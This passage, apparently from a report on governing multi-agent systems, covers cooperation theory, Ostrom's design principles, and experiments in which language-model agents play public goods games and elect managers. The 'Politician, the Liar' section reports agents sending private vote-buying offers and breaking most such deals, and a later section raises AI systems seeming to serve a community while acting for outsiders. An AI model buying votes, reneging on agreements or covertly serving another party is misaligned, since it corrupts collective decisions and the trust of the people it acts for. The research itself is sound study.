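If participation is compulsory, the population has no such route away from defection. EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion* gives the climate as an example of a joint project that nobody can leave. Sasaki's *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (2013) found a similar pattern when an institution imposes the penalties. Some penalties could sustain cooperation in a compulsory game but might fail to start it. The same penalties eventually produced cooperation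 when participation was optional.

Mathew and Boyd objected in 2009 that the result depends on special assumptions about payoffs. One assumption is that a small group is as productive as a large one. In the example, two contributors get 2 each, the same as five would. If the project needed at least four contributors to produce anything, a pair would lose their money, and a population of loners would remain loners. Another assumption is that staying out pays more than being in a group of defectors. If staying out paid −1 instead of 1, nobody would leave, and the population would be stuck with a payoff of 0.

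Later modelling supports this objection. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* finds that voluntary participation increases cooperation only in relatively large groups, and only when the payoff for staying out is within a certain range. If that payoff gets too high, cooperation falls sharply.

Earlier models let players punish defectors but not contributors. In 2011, Rand and Nowak let every kind of player punish every other kind, and punishment no longer did much to increase cooperation, because defectors and loners could use it against contributors. The problem is realistic, since some people punish generous players, and the agents in Teo's experiment often did too.

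Hosts may be able to avoid this by announcing punishments in advance. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, an institution that punishes defectors, contributors or both exists only if enough players fund it. Players can see which punishments are in force before they decide whether to contribute, and cooperation can then survive even though some players want to punish contributors.

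The freedom to join also differs from a right to be admitted. *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) reports computer simulations in which cooperation lasted when every existing member had to approve a newcomer, but not when anyone could join the group.

### People choosing between two groups

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested how people choose between institutions. At the start of each of 30 rounds, participants chose one of two groups. Each member then received 20 tokens and could contribute to the group's common pot, which grew by 60 per cent before being shared equally. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

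At first, only about a third of the participants chose the group with sanctions. By the end, 92.9 per cent were in it and contributed nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

Nearly everyone had joined by the end, so the early arrival of cooperative people can't explain the final result, although they may have joined first. Many of those who ended up contributing must have started in the other group. The participation constraint helps explain why they moved. Each member gets back 32 tokens a round if everyone contributes all 20, but keeps only 20 if nobody contributes. The 12-token difference leaves room to pay for some sanctions, and members have fewer people to punish as free-riding declines.

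### Language models given the same choice

*Corrupted by Reasoning* repeated this experiment in early 2025 with groups of seven language-model agents over 15 rounds. The endowments, the multiplier and the effects of rewards and punishments were the same. After the first 20 tokens, agents got another 20 in the second stage of each round, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on rewards and punishments. If nobody used sanctions, an agent would therefore get 52 tokens in a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

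The agents couldn't talk to each other. They saw what everyone had done in the previous five rounds, but the software reshuffled the labels each round so that no agent could follow a particular player. The prompts explained the game but didn't give the agents a goal. Reasoning models are in the lower half of the table. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Chose sanctions | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff |
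|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

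Each of the four ordinary models contributed more on average than any reasoning model. One o1-mini agent explained that without sanctions it could maximise its own payoff by contributing nothing. Llama-3.3-70B justified a full contribution by citing the project's earnings, its own payoff and the effect on how others would reward or punish it.

Joining the group with sanctions didn't guarantee cooperation. With medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined that group but contributed little more than half its tokens. With high effort, the model earned less than the 40 tokens it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, because group members lost more through punishment than they gained from the project. GPT-4o earned the most of any model and never punished anyone.

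o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each, so their places in the table are uncertain. The other models had five. In checks on Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with different game settings and wording, the contrast between the two largely held.

### What newer models do

The split between reasoning and ordinary models may no longer hold. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, on four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. When the models played a game once with no further arrangements, the recent ones nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they used reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also found that eight of nine models, all except GPT-4o, almost always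 defected in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, so the comparison with the 2025 experiment is imperfect. They also let agents make voluntary agreements. In one of their games, a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

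Suppose the players can sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. A player who defects against a cooperator now gets 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1. Each player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Without the contract, both would defect and get 1, so both do better by signing and the contract satisfies the participation constraint.

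In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and each could accept or reject the winner. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 without any arrangement to 0.80 with contracts. Letting agents instead hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated to it, raised the average to 0.70. Showing agents their partners' past behaviour raised it only to between 0.23 and 0.32.

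These contracts need someone to enforce the payments. In the experiment, software did this automatically. None of these newer tests gave agents a choice between lasting groups with and without sanctions, so it is unclear whether today's models would move to the group with sanctions, as people did in the 2006 study.

It is also unclear whether letting agents choose their group made punishment work better. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, where agents had no such choice, the option to punish reduced final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would have to run the same models under the same sanctions, with some agents choosing their group and others assigned to one.

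### The price of voluntary trade

Voluntary participation can have a cost even when nobody free-rides and the host can enforce every agreement. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know what a good is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. If it is uncertain which of them values the good more, no set of trading rules can generally meet all of these conditions:

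- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by acting on its true value.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to subsidise the trade.

Suppose a fisherman will sell a box of cod for at least 10 euros, and a restaurant's agent will pay up to 12. Each states a figure, and the house sets the price halfway between them. If both are honest, they trade at 11. But the agent doesn't know the fisherman's figure and wants a lower price, so it might say 9. The sale then fails because 9 is below the fisherman's 10, although both could have gained from it.

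The house can remove the reason to lie by charging the buyer the seller's figure and paying the seller the buyer's figure. If the restaurant states 12 euros and the fisherman states 10, the restaurant pays 10 and the fisherman receives 12. Neither can get a better price by misstating their own figure, but the house has to cover the 2-euro difference.

The house could try to recover the money through entry fees. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 euros. The shortfall then averages about 16.70 euros per meeting, so the house needs about 8.30 euros from each side. A buyer who values today's box at only 20 euros can expect to gain 2 euros from trading, because most sellers will want more than he can pay, so he won't pay 8.30 euros to enter. If the house could force everyone to attend and pay, every worthwhile trade would take place.

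When participation is voluntary and there is no subsidy, the best available rules allow a trade only when the buyer values the box at least 25 euros more than the seller. The average gain per meeting falls from about 16.70 euros to 14.10, a loss of about 16 per cent. This loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join, so it matters more for two agents negotiating alone than for a busy auction.

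When buyers choose to join also matters. If they sign up for a whole season before they know each day's values, they can expect to gain about 16.70 euros per meeting from trading and pay 8.30 in fees, so they would join willingly. The fees would cover the shortfall on average. But the arrangement fails if buyers can skip the fee on days when they don't much want fish. That commitment is harder to sustain when an AI agent reconsiders its membership every morning, unless its principal has signed up for the season.

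### When joining is a real choice

When a wholesaler sends an agent to the market, the wholesaler chooses to join and the agent carries out that choice. The agent's presence is some evidence that the market suits the wholesaler, if he knows what taking part costs him. It is weak evidence of whether the agent would have chosen the market for itself, if it has preferences at all. The agents in the 2025 experiment had to play, though they could choose between two groups.

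If an agent can earn money only by selling services on iLands, it must keep selling them or stop running. Its continued activity is therefore very weak evidence of how good the platform's rules are.

People may also accept rules because their alternatives are poor. Suppose the boats stop selling directly to the fishmonger, and his outside option falls from 160 euros a month to 50. He will now accept rules that cost him up to 150 euros a month, where his limit used to be 40. Neither the rules nor his opinion of them has improved. The auction house may even have worsened his outside option itself, by persuading the boats to sell only through the auction.

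Low departure rates are stronger evidence that members approve of a host's rules if the members have good alternatives and know about them. A host that wants to know whether its members approve therefore has to look at what they could get elsewhere. Similarly, an imbalance of power can undermine consent even when somebody has clearly said yes.

AI agents can make a person's alternatives worse without anyone intending it. A fishmonger may be allowed to bid by hand, but if the auction runs too fast for people, he has to use an agent or buy his fish somewhere else. If every nearby market is equally fast, he has little choice but to use an agent. The auction house could give him a real choice by running some auctions slowly enough for people to bid by hand.

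## Who makes and changes the rules

A company that owns a fish market can decide by itself whether to run slower auctions for people who bid by hand. If the fishermen and buyers own the market as a cooperative, they can decide together. Even if both markets have the same bidding rules today, a fishmonger who dislikes the rules can vote on them in the cooperative, while at the company's market he can only complain or leave.

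### Three levels of rules

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. In 1990 she distinguished three levels of rules, which might look like this in the cooperative:

- Operational rules govern everyday action. The winner of an auction must pay at once.
- Collective-choice rules govern how operational rules change. A committee of buyers and sellers can change the payment deadline by majority vote.
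- Constitutional rules determine who may decide, and how to make the collective-choice rules. Every boat and every registered buyer has one vote in electing the committee.

Lower-level rules are easier to change. The committee could move the payment deadline in an afternoon, but changing who elects the committee would require members to renegotiate the agreement the cooperative is based on. Members can therefore rely on the higher-level rules when they plan, even while the lower-level ones change.

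People who disagree about a deadline may still agree on how to set deadlines, because none of them knows which side of the next dispute they will be on. Ghoroghi takes this argument from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. AI agents might weaken the argument. If a wholesaler can use an agent to estimate how each voting procedure would affect him over the next thousand auctions, he has less reason to settle for a fair one.

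A vote changes a rule only because another rule gives it that effect, just as auction rules make a raised hand count as a bid. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, expresses such rules in a formal language and separates what rule-makers can do from what they should do. For example, a parliament that follows its own procedure has the power, but not the permission, to enact a law that breaks a human rights treaty. King's method checks the rules at one level against those above it and looks for the smallest edits that would make them comply.

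The order of changes can matter too. Suppose the cooperative's committee needs eight members present to vote. If eight members vote to lower that number to five, five members can then pass a change that would have been invalid before.

### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom did fieldwork on shared resources and drew on cases from countries including Spain, Switzerland and Japan. Some communities' institutions lasted and others didn't, and she identified eight principles behind the lasting ones:

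| Principle | What it requires | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Entry |
| 2. Fit with local conditions | What members take and contribute suits the state of the resource | Content of the rules |
| 3. Collective choice | People affected by the operational rules help to change them | A say in the rules |
| 4. Monitoring | Those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them | Monitoring |
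| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties come on a flexible scale | Sanctions |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Disputes |
| 7. Self-government | Outside authorities don't challenge the members' control of their institution | A say in the rules |
| 8. Nesting | Larger systems consist of smaller ones, with local ones at the base | Scale |

A system can satisfy some of these principles but not others. The governance graph in the simulated Cournot market had graduated sanctions, but the firms had no say in it. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, voted on their own guideline for AI-written text.

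Ostrom said in her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the idea that governments always manage resources better than users do. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous people took too much from a shared resource, but they took less once they could talk to each other. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl found in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* that people set up sanctioning institutions themselves. These institutions increased cooperation and made the groups better off, though not every attempt to set one up succeeded.

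*Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (2013) argues that the principles apply to many kinds of groups, not only those that share a natural resource. This makes them a reasonable starting point for online systems, but the evidence comes from people, who can't copy themselves to get a larger share of a resource, as AI agents might.

### The principles as software

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) sets out six of the eight principles as formal rules for software agents. The rules are meant for systems such as local electricity grids, where decisions come too fast and often for a person to make each one.

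In their resource game, agents share a common pool. Each round has four steps:

1. Contribute: each agent puts some of its own resources into the pool.
2. Request: each agent asks for a share.
3. Allocate: the system divides the pool among the agents.
4. Appropriate: the agents take their resources.

If the pool fills naturally, as a reservoir does, the first step is unnecessary. Software can refuse an invalid request because requesting and allocating are acts under the rules. But taking water is a physical act, so an agent may be able to take more than its allocation. The institution therefore needs monitoring and sanctions as well as prevention.

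The contribution step is a public goods game, so each agent also has an incentive to contribute nothing and benefit from what the others put in.

Pitt and colleagues wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language for working out which facts hold after each event. For example, a rule might set a member's allocation to five units if the member requested five, the pool still holds five, and the agent in the allocating role grants them. The power to allocate belongs to the role, so members can replace an agent that does the job badly. Agents can also change the rules while the system runs by opening a higher-level procedure, such as a vote, to change a lower-level one.

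Pitt and colleagues then built a simulation to test the rules. They report that the principles helped institutions last and keep their members, and conclude that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting institutions of this kind. "Sufficient" is plausible for the game they simulated, but "necessary" seems too strong, because a simulation can show that particular institutions fail without a principle but not that every other arrangement would fail too. They also didn't formalise two of the eight principles.

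Their results on costs may be more useful to a host. How much an institution should spend on running its rules depends on how its members behave. Suppose checking an agent costs 1 unit and catching a cheat saves 10. If one agent in fifty cheats, checking all fifty costs 50 units to save 10. Checking everyone saves more than it costs only if more than one in ten cheats, unless the checks also deter agents from starting to cheat.

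### Rules that families write for themselves

Software agents can propose changes in the system's formal language, but people usually agree on rules in ordinary words. The designers of uHelp, the app for single-parent families who help each other with childcare and errands, planned for this. Noriega and colleagues describe a cycle with four stages:

1. Members collectively agree on a norm.
2. An automated process translates it from ordinary language into a formal specification.
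3. The app's software changes to include it.
4. The software enforces it in members' dealings with each other.

Members then find out how the norm works in practice and can revise it.

Suppose the parents agree that only people they trust may collect a child from school. The uHelp app represents norms as "if–then" permissions, so this might become "if a volunteer's identity papers are in order and the parent has rated her at least four out of five, then she may accept the request." This rule would exclude a grandmother whom nobody has rated yet, so the parents might add an exception for relatives.

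Members could lose control in the second stage without noticing. They agreed on "people we trust", but whoever or whatever chose the threshold of four out of five decided which volunteers the app would refuse. Before the formal rule takes effect, it would help to show members a few cases it allows and a few it forbids.

Translation also can't settle conflicts between the community's values. Noriega and colleagues list both reciprocity, meaning that nobody should take help without giving any, and privacy, which includes not revealing how members behave. Enforcing reciprocity requires a record of who has helped whom, so the parents have to decide how much of that record anyone may see.

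By 2016, uHelp's developers had a working prototype and had tried it with real users. Noriega and colleagues still described two important parts as plans: a place for members to argue about proposed rule changes, and a simulator to test them before adoption. The prototype is therefore much stronger evidence that people can use such an app to coordinate favours than that a community can keep rewriting its own rules this way.

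### Should AI agents have a vote?

Only families vote on uHelp's norms, but in some markets most participants may be AI agents. Ostrom's third principle gives a say to those the rules affect. A new payment deadline affects the wholesaler who has to find the money, but it is hard to see how it affects the agent that sends the payment. On this reasoning, the wholesaler should have the vote rather than the agent.

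Giving votes to agents would also reward people for making copies of their agents. Suppose fifteen fishmongers and one wholesaler vote on whether to slow the auctions down. If each of the wholesaler's twenty agents has a vote, he controls 20 of 35 votes and wins even if every fishmonger opposes him. With one vote per principal, he has 1 of 16.

The rules on copying therefore also determine who can vote. Gurney and Morstatter don't discuss voting, but suppose every participant in their copying simulation had one vote. The simulation had eight customers and sixteen providers, and each provider had one copy. If the copies counted as new suppliers, the customers' share of the votes would fall from a third to a fifth, but it would stay at a third if they counted as licensed capacity. If they counted as successors, each provider and its copy could share one vote, as they share duties in the simulation.

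If each principal has one vote, a wholesaler could register twenty companies to get twenty votes, so the host has to know who owns them. Weighting votes by how much each member buys would remove this reason to split a company, but it would give control to the largest buyers.

Agents could still cast votes for their principals. In Ghoroghi's office building, the tenants' agent can agree to let rooms get one degree warmer than usual if the tenants receive compensation. It can't raise the absolute limit of 28 degrees, and the system logs each use of its authority. A mandate like this saves people from voting on every small change. But Ghoroghi points out that tenants will often have a representative they didn't choose. If the landlord picks the agent and writes its instructions, the landlord controls the tenants' vote.

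*Self-governing systems* (2025), an article in *Frontiers in Political Science*, argues against making AI systems full members of a political community. Members of a democracy bargain over rules with people they see as equal partners, and an AI system is not yet such a partner. The article also points out that a rule threatening members with termination would not affect an AI system as it would a person. It is unclear whose values the system would bring to the bargain, though probably its developers'. The article leaves open whether AI might one day become a person with a claim to citizenship, but gives human values priority until then.

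This leaves agents with an advisory role. In one of the article's examples, people share a workspace with AI agents that manage the heating and lighting. The agents learn what people prefer and propose changes, and the people accept, reject or modify them. Agents could also simulate a proposed rule and point out who would lose from it.

Advisers can still have a lot of control if they choose the options. Suppose an agent drafts three heating schedules, and none of them keeps the office warm after six. The staff can vote for any of the three, but none would let them work late in comfort, so they also need to be able to write their own.

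### When language models elect a manager

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when AI agents vote. Groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the pot grew by 60 per cent. The prompts told agents to maximise their own earnings.

In most of the experiments, one agent was the manager and saw what each agent had contributed, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from an agent or gave it three.

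The group held an election every five rounds. The manager defended its record, the candidates gave speeches and could send private offers to voters, and each agent cast one vote. The candidate with the most votes won, and managers could run for re-election and vote for themselves.

The models came from six families: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Single-model groups never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, and in all four the position passed between Claude and Grok.

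Managers often kept their position because rivals split the votes against them. If a manager gets two votes and three rivals get one each, the manager wins even though most of the group voted for someone else. A run-off or a ranked ballot might lead to more changes of manager. Seyedin and colleagues suggest term limits.

They also conclude that leadership changes only in mixed groups, but the evidence for this is thin. Leadership changed in only four of the 75 elections, and if those changes had been spread at random, all four would have fallen in mixed groups about 16 per cent of the time. Keeping a manager also doesn't show that an election failed. In the main experiment with mixed groups, nearly every agent contributed something in every round, so voters may have had little reason to want a change.

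Paying the manager 5 tokens a round had a clearer effect. The following figures are private offers to trade votes for rewards, per 100 turns by an agent:

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Offers became less common when the position cost the manager 3 tokens a round. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace in full. Vote-buying does less lasting damage to an election when the buyer doesn't pay, but a host can hardly rely on buyers to break their deals.

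Public discussion seems to have helped agents cooperate, as it helped people in Ostrom's laboratory studies. In groups without a manager, agents contributed something 59 per cent of the time when they couldn't communicate, 92 per cent when they could post public messages, and 70 per cent when they could only send private ones. A host that lets agents hold elections could therefore reasonably require them to campaign in public.

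Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup at most five times and reported no margins of error, so small differences may be due to chance. No people took part. The agents couldn't leave, which removed one source of pressure on a bad manager. They chose who would apply the rules but couldn't change them, so the experiment doesn't show what rules AI agents would write.

### Three recent designs

Three recent works propose ways to organise rule-making where AI agents take part. Ghoroghi's July 2026 research agenda covers buildings, Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026) covers agents across the whole internet, and *Self-governing systems* covers communities of people and AI with no outside authority.

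| | Who can change the rules | Who can overrule a change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghoroghi | For everyday rules, the parties they bind. For entrenched rules, every class of party together, after notice and with a person's approval | Any class of party, or the person who must approve, can block a change to an entrenched rule | One invented example |
| Ruan | A law-making body, whose form is left open | A constitution and a set of core human values limit what it may decide | A review of public documents about OpenClaw |
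| *Self-governing systems* | The members, while the system is running | No outside authority. Agreed limits and procedures for disputes constrain the members | Conceptual argument and examples |

Ghoroghi is the most specific about procedure. Requiring consent from every class protects tenants from a deal between the landlord and the electricity grid, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. If five classes must agree, and each independently accepts a good amendment four times in five, only about a third of good amendments would pass. Ghoroghi treats which rules to entrench, and how firmly, as a research problem.

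Ruan starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's claim that every lasting society has to secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into four, which gives sixteen institutions, including a legislature, a constitution, a court of appeal and a body that watches for drift away from human values. This separates jobs that a platform's owner might otherwise do alone. But Ruan says the legislature could be anything from a stakeholder forum to a benevolent dictatorship, which leaves the main question of who decides unanswered.

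Ruan also checked OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, and the services around it against 64 functions that the sixteen institutions should perform. Ruan's main estimate was that at most 19 per cent of these functions were present, and the figure ranged from 17 to 30 per cent under different assumptions. The review found no working coordination between institutions. It is a useful list of what OpenClaw lacks, but it can't show that adding the missing institutions would make agents safer. Ruan calls the scheme an organising aid rather than a claim that evidence could refute.

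*Self-governing systems* is more concerned with what people may lose. As AI systems take on supervisory work, people may end up choosing only among options that software gives them. An AI system may also appear to serve a community while acting for someone outside it. The article says that involving AI in decisions about the constitution or citizenship may be unsafe. It also argues for limits on self-government, because a community with unlimited power to rewrite its rules tends to produce contradictory ones. Those limits need protection from the people they constrain, which is difficult when no outside authority can enforce them.

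*Self-governing systems* holds that members sometimes need to break the rules, because breaking a rule can show that it should change. By contrast, the verifier in Ghoroghi's agenda blocks any command that might take an occupied room above 28 degrees, so nobody in the building can break the limit to find out whether 28.5 would be harmless. The occupants could agree to a supervised trial on one floor instead, but they would first have to persuade every class of party to allow it.
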